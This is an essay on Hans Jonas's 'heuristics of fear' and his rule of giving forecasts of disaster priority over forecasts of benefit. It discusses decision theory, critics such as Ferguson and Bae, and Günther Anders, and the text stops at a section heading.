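# Hans Jonas's heuristics of fear and the priority of bad forecasts over good ones

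## Jonas and the problem of acting on uncertain forecasts

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher who taught in New York and became famous late in life for an ethics of technology. He asked what people owe to those who will live long after them, now that technology can permanently ruin the conditions of human life. Part of his answer was that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict and the stakes are very large, the forecast of disaster should count for more than the forecast of benefit. Jonas called the method behind this advice a "heuristics of fear". The word "heuristics" comes from the Greek verb for finding. People imagine losing something, notice that the thought frightens them, and so find out what they value and have to protect.

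Jonas's advice to give bad forecasts priority over good ones comes from *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 as *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* and in English in 1984. The advice makes more sense as a response to a specific problem than as simple pessimism. Since at least 1972, Jonas had been working on the problem that the effects of technology reach much further into the future than anyone can predict.

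### From the lecture to the book

Jonas studied under Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann (Nielsen-Sikora 2015, *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*). His early research dealt with Gnosticism, an ancient current of religious thought that sees the world as worthless and human beings as strangers in it. He later turned to the philosophy of biology, and argued that every organism has purposes of its own because it works to stay alive. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, connects this turn to Jonas's break with Heidegger, whose support for Nazism Jonas never forgave. Jonas's case for a duty to the future depends on this view of nature as containing purposes, and therefore values.

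Jonas came to ethics late and somewhat by accident. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, places the start near the end of the 1960s, when Jonas was a professor at the New School for Social Research in New York and was writing, often for particular occasions, about medical experiments on human subjects and the definition of death. In September 1972 he gave a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, to a congress of learned societies in religion in Los Angeles. Jonas (1972) claimed there that modern technology had changed the nature of human action so much that ethics had to change too. Nielsen-Sikora dates Jonas's work on his book from about April of that year, so the lecture looks like an early report on work already under way. The book's first chapter keeps the order of the lecture almost part for part.

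The book did unusually well for a work of metaphysics. Theis says that it resonated in Germany, where awareness of ecological and nuclear dangers was growing, and that the environmental movement adopted it but read it selectively. *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) describes its influence on the German Greens. Jonas recalled in his memoirs that members of every party invoked him in the Bundestag, and that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each refused to let the other claim him.

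### An imperative that depends on the future

In Jonas's account, earlier ethics dealt with people who live at the same time. Neighbours, friends, enemies and rulers had claims on one another, and nobody had to ask whether humanity would continue to exist. Jonas takes Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative as an example. Under this rule, you should act only on a principle that you could will to be a universal law, which excludes principles that contradict themselves when everyone follows them. But there is no contradiction in humanity one day ending, or in people now living securing their happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. If that is wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than logical inconsistency.

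Under the new imperative Jonas proposes, people should act so that the effects of what they do "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also puts it negatively, forbidding acts that destroy the future possibility of such life, and more bluntly: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In the last version, people should include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things they aim for when they make a choice today.

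Jonas uses the word "genuine" because he wants more than the survival of some members of the species. He distinguishes humanity's *existence*, that there are human beings at all, from its *essence*, that they live a genuinely human life. In the lecture he worries about drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn, electrodes that pacify aggressive people, and genetic redesign, none of which would necessarily kill anyone.

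Jonas is fairly open that he can't yet prove his imperative. For now he offers it as an axiom, about as persuasive and as hard to prove as the claim that a world is better than no world.

Kant thought that an ordinary person with no experience of the world could still work out what duty demands, because his test depends only on the principle behind the act. Jonas's test depends on effects, including the combined effects of whole societies (he says that it applies to public policy more than to private conduct). Judging a policy on energy or pesticides by his test therefore requires a forecast of what will happen in fifty or two hundred years.

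### Power outruns foresight

Jonas begins the lecture with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In the poem, people plough the earth and net fish, but the earth never tires and the sea never empties. In such a world, the good and bad results of an act lie close to it, and nobody blames a well-meaning person for remote consequences that no one could have foreseen. Jonas writes that the "short arm of human power" did not require long-range prediction.

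The effects of modern technology spread over the whole planet and over generations, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate. Each change alters the situation in which the next takes place, so people keep having to act in unprecedented conditions, where past experience is a poor guide. Jonas concludes that knowing the consequences becomes a duty and that ignorance is no longer an excuse.

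Nobody can fully meet this duty. Predictive knowledge, Jonas says, "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) brings together passages from the book that help to explain why. Forecasting the results of a technology takes a higher degree of science than the technology itself contains. A chemist can make an insecticide by knowing what kills insects, but forecasting its effects requires knowing what it does to soil, rivers, birds, farm prices and the insects' own evolution, all interacting over decades. Jonas thought that even the predictions of single disciplines were still uncertain, and doubted whether anyone would ever be able to compute the whole.

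Some of this is dated, since environmental models are far better than they were in the 1970s. But the gap between people's power to act and their ability to foresee the effects may persist, because the science that improves forecasts also gives people new powers whose effects they then have to forecast. Whether foresight could catch up in a particular field is partly an empirical question, which Jonas's general claim doesn't settle for every technology.

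He was writing while forecasting was in fashion. Nielsen-Sikora describes how "futurology" grew into an academic field in the 1960s and 1970s, with a centre for research on the future opening in Berlin in 1968 and a Max Planck institute under Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in 1970. The futurologists shared an ideal of scientific objectivity and still disagreed about the outlook. Ossip Flechtheim, and later the Club of Rome, whose report *The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, painted a dark picture. Herman Kahn and the Hudson Institute stressed the opportunities, and Kahn was willing to forecast two hundred years ahead. Anyone who turned to this field for guidance would have come away with a bad prognosis and a good one about much the same future. (By a bad or good prognosis Jonas means a forecast of disaster or of benefit; he also speaks of the "prophecy of doom" and the "prophecy of bliss".)

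### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a standard method for calculating what to choose when the outcome is unknown, and this method helps show where Jonas's problem lies.

Take a farmer who must choose between two crops. Barley earns 40,000 euros whatever the weather. Maize earns 70,000 in a wet summer and 20,000 in a dry one. Local records show that six summers in ten are wet. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For maize this is

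0.6 × 70,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 = 42,000 + 8,000 = 50,000 euros.

That beats barley's 40,000, so a farmer who wants the highest expected value plants maize. This is a case of *risk*, because the farmer knows the probabilities but not what the summer will bring.

Now suppose that the farmer has just moved to a valley that has no weather records. Call the unknown probability of a wet summer *p*. The expected value of maize is then 20,000 + 50,000 × *p*, which is higher than barley's 40,000 only if *p* is above 0.4. The farmer has no good way to find out whether it is. This is *uncertainty*, where the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. If one neighbour puts *p* at 0.7, maize has an expected value of 55,000. If another puts it at 0.2, the figure is 30,000 and barley is the better choice. Both calculations are correct, but they give the farmer no reason to believe one neighbour over the other.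 The farmer could use a personal best guess, as many decision theorists would recommend, but then the choice of crop depends on that guess.

Jonas's cases are much closer to what decision theorists call uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, than to risk, where they are known. The large technologies he has in mind create situations that have never occurred before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate probabilities. Jonas himself doesn't draw this distinction as decision theorists do, and he describes the available forecasts loosely, as possible or at best probable.

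In 1972 Jonas had only a partial answer to this problem. He said that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is a reason for restraint, "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself". But he wanted a theory that would yield actual rules, and he admitted that "here is where I get stuck". He thought fear worked well enough for dangers that would still hit the people who caused them, but failed for the distant ones, "which here matter the most". Awe of the sacred might have filled the gap, but he thought ethics could no longer count on religion.

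### The two preliminary duties

In the second chapter of the book, Jonas wants a "science of hypothetical prediction", or "comparative futurology", that works out what could follow from present courses of action, as far ahead as the evidence allows. Its predictions are hypothetical because they take the form "if we go on like this, then probably that". Jonas expects this science to lengthen our foresight but not to give us foreknowledge, and he grants that it will still fall short of what technology sets in motion.

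Two duties go with it. They are preliminary in that they come before any decision about what to do:

1. People must form a picture of the distant effects of their collective action.
2. They must summon a feeling that fits the picture.

The duty to picture distant effects mostly requires research, along with imagination. The harm has not happened and may be unlike anything anyone has experienced, so people have to form an idea of it deliberately.

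The duty to summon a fitting feeling is odder. Jonas bases it on the view that ethics must explain both why an obligation binds and how it moves people. Even a perfect proof of a duty would do nothing for people unable to feel its pull, and the fate of people who don't exist yet does not, by itself, frighten anyone very much. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher whom Ferguson cites, similarly draws on psychological research to argue that imagined cases generally move people less than things they see directly. Without some effort, Jonas thinks, the forecasts will feed only "idle curiosity or equally idle pessimism". His aim is therefore partly to prevent pessimism, in the sense of sitting back and expecting the worst.

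Jonas contrasts the fear he wants with the fear in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Hobbes's fear of violent death arises on its own when people face danger. Jonas's fear is a "spiritual" one on behalf of others, which people have to cultivate: "we must educate our soul to a willingness to let itself be affected".

An obvious objection is that nobody can feel afraid on command, and it makes no sense to demand what people can't do. Ferguson takes this seriously, and reads the duty as requiring us to imagine what a forecast would mean for the people living through it and to let our emotional habits change as a result. That seems right as a reading of Jonas, who speaks of "making room" for the influence of the future on our feelings, and of readiness and education. It also makes the demand much more modest than it first sounds, since a person could fulfill it and still not feel much on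 a given day.

### How the second chapter fits together

The heuristics of fear belongs to the first of the chapter's five parts, on the knowledge that an ethics of the future needs. Jonas uses forecasts there mainly to find out which principles people hold, and he thinks a merely possible future is enough for that because the forecast serves as an illustration. If people are repelled by the thought of doctors keeping everyone contented by stimulating the brain directly, they learn something about what they value in human life, whether or not this ever happens.

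A government deciding whether to permit the device, however, does need to know what is likely to happen, and anyone who wants to go ahead can answer an alarming forecast with a reassuring one. Jonas responds by bringing the uncertainty itself into ethical theory and looking for a rule about how to act under it. He presents this priority rule in the second part, titled "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". Under the rule, the bad prognosis counts for more where the stakes are very large and forecasts conflict. In the preface he calls the rule "pragmatic" and derives it from the size of the stakes together with the weakness of our predictions.

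In the third part, "The Element of Wager in Human Action", Jonas observes that nearly all action gambles with something, often with things that belong to other people. This leads him to the wager ban, which forbids ever staking the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

The chapter presents the fear first, then the priority rule, then the ban, which is roughly the reverse of the order of justification. Jonas says that the ban is the axiom that validates the priority rule, and the ban itself needs a reason why there should be human beings in the future at all. He looks for that reason in the last two parts of the chapter, "The Duty to Ensure a Future" and "Being and Ought-to-Be", and then in the metaphysics of purpose and value that fills the next two chapters of the book. A reader who rejects the metaphysics may still accept the priority rule, but will need some other argument for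 it.

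## Fear as a way to discover what is at stake

Jonas sets out the heuristics of fear in a few dense pages at the start of his second chapter. In everyday English, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives up some accuracy for speed. Ferguson finds a little of that sense in Jonas, who speaks of a revulsion that "acts ahead of knowledge". But Ferguson thinks Jonas mainly uses the word in its older sense, to mean a way of discovering something. People can discover a value in this way well before they have a theory of why it matters.

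### The argument step by step

With the steps pulled apart a little more than Jonas pulls them, the argument goes:

1. People notice evils more easily than goods.
2. They therefore often learn what they value only when something threatens it.
3. The worst evils that technology may bring have never happened, so nobody has run into them.
4. People must therefore imagine these evils on purpose, and vividly enough to be frightened.
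5. What they recoil from shows them what they have to protect.

Jonas calls the perception of evil "infinitely easier" than the perception of good. People notice an evil even when they aren't looking for it, and they disagree about it less. People in a town that has always had clean water hardly think about it. After a chemical spill, everyone can say what is wrong without defining a good water supply, and many people notice for the first time what they used to have.

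This seems right for thirst, pain and hunger. It is less obvious for the cases that set Jonas apart from others who worry about survival. Many people would happily take a drug that made them reliably content and see nothing evil in it. So people agree less about evils when the question moves from humanity's existence to its essence, which is where Jonas most needs agreement.

Jonas's claim that people notice a loss sooner than a gain doesn't show that the loss matters more, so he needs separate arguments for giving bad forecasts priority over good ones.

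Jonas claims that people know what is at stake only once they know it is in danger. Taken literally, this is too strong, since parents know that they love their children without seeing them in danger. But a threat does make people notice things they took for granted and rank things they never had to compare. This weaker claim is enough for Jonas, because he only needs fear to be a good way of finding out what people value, not the only way.

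At the third step, the method departs from ordinary experience. Hobbes's first readers had lived through a civil war and didn't need help picturing a violent death, but nobody has lived on a ruined planet or among people whom engineers have redesigned.

Dinneen points out that Jonas reverses the old practice of casuistry, in which lawyers and moral theologians tested accepted principles on difficult cases. Jonas wants a "casuistry of the imagination" that invents cases in order to find principles nobody has yet stated. The cases needn't be probable for this purpose, just as law students can learn real principles from invented disputes.

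### A future full of contented people

Suppose that by the year 2300 humanity has a stable population of two billion, with no hunger or war. Every embryo receives a genetic change that keeps the person cheerful for life, whatever happens. One day a bridge collapses because an engineer skipped an inspection. The survivors are cheerful, and so is the engineer. It doesn't occur to anyone that somebody was responsible for preventing the collapse. If asked, they would all say that life is good.

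Humanity is in no danger of dying out in this world, and anyone who simply added up the happiness in it would rate it highly. Many readers will still recoil from it, and using the heuristic means asking what they are recoiling from.

One way to find out what is at stake is to change a detail of the case and see whether the horror goes away. If the genetic change only prevents severe depression, and people still grieve, quarrel and feel guilty, most of the horror goes away, so neither genetic intervention nor happiness can be the whole of what was frightening. If the engineer is again unable to be troubled by what he did, the horror returns. People seem to be afraid of losing something like answerability, meaning the ability to see a thing as one's own to look after and to mind having failed it.

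*The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes a passage in which Jonas says that we should watch over future people's duty "to be truly human" more than their right to happiness. He considers happiness too uncertain a concept to serve as the criterion. He fears that our "utopian" technology could rob future people of the capacity to think of themselves as having duties at all. This capacity for responsibility is a large part of what he means by the essence of humanity.

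(Changing one detail at a time isn't Jonas's own procedure. He mostly relies on the recoil itself, which is a weakness, because a shudder can have several causes.)

Jonas is making three claims about fear at once, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

- **Fear as evidence.** If people recoil from an imagined loss, that is a reason to think that they would be losing something valuable.
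- **Fear as a motive.** Fear gets people to act on obligations that would otherwise leave them cold.
- **Fear as a duty.** People ought to cultivate this fear where it doesn't arise by itself.

A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet may get a smoker to stop, but it doesn't teach the smoker that lungs are valuable. Someone else may learn what she cares about from the contented world and then act on conviction, without being frightened again. The duty to cultivate fear is the least independent of the three claims, because it would be pointless to oblige people to cultivate a feeling that neither informed nor moved them.

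### Recoil and mere habit

An obvious objection to using fear as evidence is that people recoil from whatever is strange. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, a year before Jonas's book came out, and the prospect of "test-tube babies" alarmed many commentators, though most of the alarm faded. Anyone who relied on those fears at the time might have concluded that people deeply valued conception without laboratories, but most people turned out not to. If the objection is right, fear reveals only an attachment to the familiar. Franzini Tibaldeo notes that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who defends the technological enhancement of human beings, criticises Jonas as a conservative thinker.

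Jonas concedes part of this. He writes that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared," and calls the heuristics of fear "not the last word in the search for goodness" but "an extremely useful first word". Fear points people to something that may be worth protecting, and they then have to think about whether it is.

Jonas has a further reason for not treating fear as the final authority. In *The Phenomenon of Life*, his earlier book on the philosophy of biology, he argued that nobody can diagnose an emergency without some idea of what would not be one, just as the idea of sickness implies an idea of health. Fear therefore already depends on a standard, perhaps a vague one, which it helps people notice. For this reason, Franzini Tibaldeo insists, against a reading by Denis Müller, that Jonas bases his imperative on a theory of being and of responsibility, not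 on fear. The imperative therefore still holds if a particular fear turns out to be habit.

But this doesn't help anyone sort the fears. I think the best reply on Jonas's behalf starts from the difference between the two examples.

People alarmed by in vitro fertilisation could later meet the children and judge the results with their faculties unchanged, so getting used to it was a fair test of their fear. Growing accustomed to engineered contentment would not be, because the treatment itself would produce the approval. Fear therefore deserves more weight when the feared change would also alter the people who later judge it.

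Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed another check, the reversal test. Someone who objects to a change in one direction should ask whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. If they would welcome neither, they should explain why things happen to be best as they are. The fear of losing answerability does fairly well on this test, since many people would be glad if human beings were somewhat more able to take responsibility than they are now. A horror of any genetic change does worse, because it is hard to say what someone who feels it would want more of.

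Jonas cannot use fear to persuade a reader who looks at the contented world and does not recoil, so he has to rely on his metaphysics.

### Fear on behalf of others

A different problem with fear as a motive is that the people in danger don't exist yet. Bae's *“The Heuristics of Fear” in Hans Jonas’ Ethics of Responsibility* (2023) identifies three kinds of fear in Jonas: a "pathological" fear that paralyses reason, an everyday timidity that weakens it, and the rational fear that Jonas wants. Hobbes's fear of violent death belongs to the first kind.

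A person who is frightened only for himself stops being afraid on learning that the danger will arrive long after his death, but the fear Jonas means persists. In a later essay Jonas calls it an "unselfish fear", and Ferguson quotes him describing it as a kind of anticipatory pity for generations "damned in advance".

Jonas's model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn child. *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit* (Moser, 2016) begins with Jonas's definition of responsibility as care for another being, which people recognise as a duty and which turns into worry when that being is under threat. The worried person asks what will happen to it if he doesn't look after it. Because this kind of fear already contains a task, Jonas expects it to lead to action.

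Höfele (2020), in *New Technologies and the “Heuristics of Fear”*, traces the history of fear back through Heidegger to Hegel, and both accounts resemble Jonas's. In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the fear of death shakes everything fixed in a bondsman, and through this fear, together with service and work, he gains a sense of himself. Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) treats moods as revealing the world to people before they form any theory about it. For Heidegger, fear is about something definite, while anxiety is about nothing in particular and confronts people with their own existence as a whole.

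Jonas keeps the idea that a feeling can disclose what neutral observation misses. But in Hegel and Heidegger, the frightened person mainly learns about himself. Heidegger says that fearing for another is, strictly speaking, a way of fearing for oneself, because one fears losing the life one shares with that person. Jonas needs this to be false, since nobody now alive will share a life with the people of 2300. He also needs fear rather than anxiety, because people can only protect something definite, and anxiety has no definite object.

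### Anders and blindness to the apocalypse

Günther Anders worked on a closely related problem two decades earlier. He too had studied under Husserl and Heidegger, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) also introduces him as Hannah Arendt's first husband and an activist against the atomic bomb. His central idea was that people can now make far more than they can picture. Schraube, in *Torturing Things*, calls this the "Promethean discrepancy" and quotes Anders's remark that "we are smaller than ourselves".

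Günther Anders ended volume 1 of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, first published in German in 1956, with an essay on the bomb and the roots of our "apocalypse blindness". One section is about developing the moral imagination and the "plasticity of feeling", the idea that people can stretch their capacity to feel. According to Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, Anders compared the training he had in mind to the spiritual exercises that Ignatius of Loyola devised for his own times. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) give a duty to fear a concrete form, with the instruction that one's first thought on waking should be "Atom".

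Anders had some experience of the blindness himself. It took him time before he could write about the bomb, and Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* quotes his explanation that his "mouth and skin were on strike" in the face of what had happened. He knew what had happened and cared about it, but the event was too big for him to feel.

Anders and Jonas disagree about the bomb. Jonas thought nuclear war was the easier danger to avoid, because a sane fear of it readily supports reason. He worried more about the slow damage from too much production, consumption and population growth, which does not frighten people from day to day. Anders thought people failed to fear even the bomb.

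If Anders is right, distance in time is only part of the obstacle. Jonas wants people to treat a remote evil as if it were close, but a close danger can still be too large to take in. That would be a reason to imagine one person's day in a ruined world rather than the number of dead. Jonas doesn't give this advice, though his appeal to the newborn child suggests a similar approach.

### Whether fear lasts, and Bae's case for compassion

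Bae doubts that even unselfish fear can play the role Jonas gives it. Drawing on Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, a philosopher of emotion, Bae argues that a future event moves people only if it is much larger than the events around them and seems imminent. Someone may shudder at a forecast for the next century, but the fear fades when nothing bad happens in the following weeks. Meanwhile, people have more immediate fears, such as poverty, isolation and bullying at work. Bae thinks it would be quite wrong to call them immoral for having no fear left for distant generations.

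Fear can also turn into anger or resentment. Bae gives the example of a person about to lose his social position through a misunderstanding or someone's scheming. His fear is reasonable at first, but he may become angry or resentful if he fails to put things right. Bae also cites the philosopher Im Hong-bin's point that the people most willing to listen to Jonas probably live responsibly already, while people who care mainly about their own interests may take his warning as advice to save themselves.

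In Jonas's account, people recognise the danger, feel fear and then act responsibly. As a remedy, Bae adds compassion between the fear and the action, arguing that compassion includes a readiness to help, whereas people who merely feel pity keep their distance. Bae takes from Martha Nussbaum two beliefs that compassion involves: that someone's suffering is serious, and that the person doesn't deserve it. Future people haven't done anything to deserve what their ancestors leave them. Bae goes through seven possible routes, including one on which a person feels both fear and compassion and still does nothing. Bae presents the amended route as an improvement, on which fewer people should drop out before acting, but not as a complete answer.

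The amendment is sensible but smaller than it looks, because Jonas had already described his fear as a form of pity. Compassion also seems to share fear's weakness, since Bae quotes Aristotle as saying that people feel little or no compassion for misfortunes remote in time.

Compassion fits Jonas's own worst cases even less well. If humanity dies out, the people who never come into existence don't suffer, yet Bae treats their non-existence as the gravest of sufferings, which is hard to understand. The contented people of 2300 don't suffer either. Bae could answer with Adam Smith, who held that we feel for others by imagining ourselves in their place. A reader who does this with the cheerful engineer may well pity him for a lack that he can't see. But that reader must already have noticed the lack through the recoil. Compassion probably helps most with future people who will be hungry, flooded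 or ill, and much less with extinction or the loss of humanity's essence.

### Whether anyone can have a duty to fear

Ferguson starts by noting that Jonas's command to feel fear is odd. When people say that someone ought to feel an emotion, they usually mean that the emotion fits the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Jonas believes all of this about fear for future generations, but he also says that we ought to bring the fear about in ourselves. Ferguson finds the same demand in the climate activist Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at Davos, where she told her audience that she wanted them to panic and to feel the fear she felt every day.

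Ferguson turns to Aristotle to make sense of this. In the *Rhetoric*, fear is a pain or disturbance that comes from the appearance of a future evil. The Greek word for "appearance" is *phantasia*, which also means imagination, and Aristotle holds that imagining, unlike perceiving, is at least sometimes up to us, since we can picture a thing that isn't there. Fear then makes the thing seem close at hand and makes people inclined to deliberate. In the *Politics*, Aristotle advises those who care about a constitution to make distant dangers seem near, so that the citizens keep watch like sentries at night.

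Aristotle gives this task to lawgivers, but Jonas, as Ferguson reads him, gives it to every citizen to do for himself. Ferguson illustrates this with a driver who once narrowly avoided a collision. When she approaches the same junction again, she deliberately recalls the near miss and what might have followed. She may not feel afraid, but she drives more carefully.

This reading fits well with a title in JonasKGA, the critical edition of Jonas's works, *Die Bereitschaft zur Furcht ist ein sittliches Gebot* ("Readiness to fear is a moral commandment"). But the Aristotelian element comes more from Ferguson than from Jonas. When the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer wrote to Jonas that the book had shown him how important Aristotle was becoming, Jonas was puzzled, and recalled that Aristotle hadn't played much of a role in his own thinking.

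If the duty is to perform acts of imagination, as Ferguson concludes, people can fulfil it, but fear becomes somewhat less useful as evidence. A civil servant might spend an honest hour picturing the contented world and feel nothing. She has done her duty, but the method works through recoil, and she has felt none. Perhaps nothing of value is at stake, perhaps she is tired, or perhaps, as Anders would suspect, what is at stake is too big for her to respond to. She can't tell which, and Jonas doesn't explain how she could.

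Ferguson also doubts that people need emotion to take future generations into account. He cites the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who argues that a person can understand duty and right without being in any emotional state. Jonas would probably answer that deduction needs "vividness of imagination" before knowledge of the future can change what people do now. Ferguson replies that this is starting to sound like armchair psychology.

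The objection seriously weakens Jonas's stronger claims, such as that sentiment alone can sway the will. Governments build sea walls based on engineers' calculations, and it isn't clear that anyone has to be frightened first. The objection is less of a problem for a modest version of the duty to cultivate fear. If argument moves only some people, a society still has a reason to cultivate fear, provided that frightening people gets them to act, which is a question for experiments.

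Ferguson also objects that Jonas doesn't say who should fear, or how much. It isn't clear whether children should, or from what age. The demand may also be unfair to people who find it unusually hard to imagine what others feel. Ferguson suggests that the demand might vary with a person's power, contribution to the damage and emotional capacity.

Jonas's theory can supply part of an answer. As Moser shows, responsibility in his theory grows with power, and the powerful have to justify themselves to whatever is vulnerable to them. By that standard, the duty to imagine falls mostly on the ministers, executives and engineers who can start or stop a technology, and hardly at all on a ten-year-old. Jonas also says that everyone contributes to the danger simply by belonging to modern society, so ordinary adults have some of this duty too, but he need not ask as much of them as of a minister.

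Jonas says only that the amount of fear should be "appropriate". If that means proportionate to the evil, fear of the end of humanity would have no upper limit, and nobody could live or think clearly with such a fear. It would be better to judge the amount by the fear's purpose. People need enough fear to notice what they stand to lose and start deliberating, but not so much that they can no longer deliberate.

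## Why the bad forecast should outweigh the good one

Fear may get people to deliberate about a technology, but they will usually have more than one forecast to consider. Jonas's advice for this situation is the priority rule, which he states "primitively" in a single sentence near the start of the second part of his chapter. It says that people should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

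In the German sentence, reprinted in Gabriel's *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (2018), Jonas asks people to give prophecies of doom more *Gehör*, a hearing. The Spanish edition, *Principio de la responsabilidad*, has *crédito* instead, which a reader could easily take as advice about what to believe. The German is closer to what he means. People can give a prophecy a hearing without believing it, as a judge can with a witness.

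Without a rule that gives priority to bad forecasts, Jonas thinks, people can pick the forecast that suits their interests, or say that nobody knows enough to give up a known benefit for an unknown harm. They can also tell themselves that "we" will have time to correct mistakes, although the people who would have to correct them aren't born yet. Governments normally want fairly certain predictions before they give up a benefit that is near and sure, and long-range forecasts never become that certain.

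### What the rule covers

Jonas applies the rule to matters of a certain magnitude, those with "apocalyptic potential". In private decisions, he recommends ignoring speculation about the distant future, whether hopeful or frightening. Someone thinking about a job abroad, for example, can do nothing useful with visions of how the move might affect the world in two hundred years. Jonas even calls not brooding on the unknown a precondition of effective virtue.

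Under this rule, a bad prognosis is a forecast that an action will or may destroy humanity's existence or essence. Theis quotes an essay in which Jonas describes biological engineering as a break "of potentially metaphysical significance", because human beings can now directly redesign themselves, down to their heredity. A forecast of the contented world of 2300 is therefore a bad prognosis. A forecast that a dam will flood three villages is a reason against the dam but not a bad prognosis in this sense, so officials can weigh it against the benefits in the usual way.

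Jonas's rule is harder to apply to large harms that fall short of the loss of humanity as a whole, such as a war that kills a tenth of all people, because he sets no threshold for them. He derives the rule from a ban on staking humanity as a whole, so the safest interpretation is that it covers such a war only if the war might lead to the loss of the whole.

Jonas is also unclear about whether a mere possibility of disaster is enough to give the bad forecast priority. In the second part of the chapter, he gives precedence to catastrophic possibilities that are "serious and sufficiently founded", and distinguishes them from pessimistic fantasies. A few pages later he says that mere possibilities of this kind are unacceptable risks, which no opposite possibility makes more acceptable.

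The two passages are consistent if "founded" describes the reasoning behind a forecast and not its probability. A founded forecast sets out the steps by which an action could lead to the loss, each compatible with what people know, even if nobody can say how probable the whole sequence is. A prediction that a machine will "somehow" ruin humanity is not founded. This seems the best reading, but Jonas offers no test for "sufficiently", so much depends on who applies the word.

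### A rule for deciding, not for believing

Jonas describes his method as an inversion of Descartes. Descartes, looking for something that nobody could doubt, resolved to treat everything doubtful as false. Jonas tells people to treat a doubtful possibility of the relevant kind as if it were certain, but only for the purposes of the decision. Nurses do something similar when they handle every blood sample as though it carried a dangerous virus, even though they would bet that any particular sample was harmless.

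A person can therefore follow the rule while thinking the good forecast is more likely. Jonas is less clear about how much more likely it must be to outweigh the bad one.

On a *strict* reading, a founded bad forecast always takes priority, however strong the evidence for the good one. On a *weak* reading, it takes priority when the evidence for the two is about equally good, but may not when the evidence clearly favours the good one.

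Both readings have support in the text. Jonas says to give the bad prognosis "more weight", but a forecast with more weight can still be outweighed. He gives well-founded dangers precedence even over hopes that are no worse founded, which describes a tie. But he also says that the bad prognosis should have the last word in the decision, and the phrase "as if certain" leaves no room for contrary evidence.

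Jonas also states the rule in Latin, *in dubio pro malo*, "when in doubt, for the bad". It echoes *in dubio pro reo*, the legal maxim that doubt favours the accused. Under that maxim, a criminal court has to acquit on a reasonable doubt even when it thinks the accused is probably guilty. If Jonas meant the parallel seriously, a reasonable doubt about humanity's safety would be enough to stop a project that is probably safe. The formula would then go beyond the weak reading, which treats the rule as a tie-breaker.

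Jonas most likely held the strict reading, because he bases the rule on a ban on gambling with humanity, which applies even when the odds are good. A reader who doesn't accept the ban has to rely on the three arguments he gives before it.

### Hits, misses and the size of the step

In his first argument, Jonas compares an untried undertaking to a shot at a target, which can hit in one way and miss in innumerable ways. In small matters, he says, people can accept many misses for the sake of a rare hit. In great matters they can accept few, and in the greatest, where a mistake is irreversible and affects the foundations of the whole human enterprise, they can accept none.

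Evolution makes countless errors, but it works in small steps that never put the whole at risk, and it slowly selects a few small successes from among the errors. Modern technology compresses many tiny steps into a few colossal ones, so people also lose the time they would need to correct mistakes.

The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher had given the point about size a mathematical form in 1930. Picture an organism as a point at a distance *D* from the form that would best suit its surroundings, and a mutation as a move of length *r* in a random direction. In three dimensions, the chance that the move brings the organism closer to the best form is

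½ × (1 − *r*/2*D*).

A tiny move is an improvement almost half the time. If *r* equals *D*, the chance is one in four, and if *r* is 2*D* or more, it is zero. Real organisms vary in far more than three respects, which makes large random moves even less likely to help.

But engineers choose the direction of their changes. A suspension bridge is a very large step from a plank across a stream, yet its designers usually succeed. Someone who knows roughly where the target is can take large steps and still get closer to it, so Jonas can't apply the odds of blind mutation to planned change.

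Jonas anticipates this objection. He denies that people who direct evolution replace chance with a safer plan, because their plans depend on long-range forecasts they can't make. His reply is strongest if we separate the effect engineers intend from all the others. The insecticide DDT killed insects as planned, but its effect on falcon eggshells was as unplanned as that of a random change.

This rescues part of the argument, because it gives a reason to expect large interventions to have unplanned effects. But an unplanned effect is not usually a catastrophe. The target image blurs this difference, since a shot that lands an inch from the centre and a shot that kills a spectator are both misses. We can't work out how probable the worst outcome is by counting the ways something can go wrong. Jonas also makes evolution look safer than it is. Most species that have ever existed are extinct,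 so evolution has been safe for life as a whole but not for individual species, and Jonas wants to protect humanity in particular.

If correct, the argument would also leave much less need for the special rule it is meant to support. Jonas speaks of an evident disproportion of probabilities, which amounts to saying that large untried ventures are more likely to go badly than well. If so, such ventures would often have a negative expected value, which would be reason enough to reject them.

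Jonas's remark about irreversible mistakes is more promising, because it holds even where successes greatly outnumber failures. Suppose that a society takes a hundred large gambles, each with a 99 per cent chance of going well, and that a single failure is final. The chance of getting through all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If people could repair each failure, the same odds would be excellent. So even someone who expects each gamble to succeed should give extra weight to a forecast of irreversible loss, but this argument doesn't show that the bad forecast should always prevail.

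### Free at the first step

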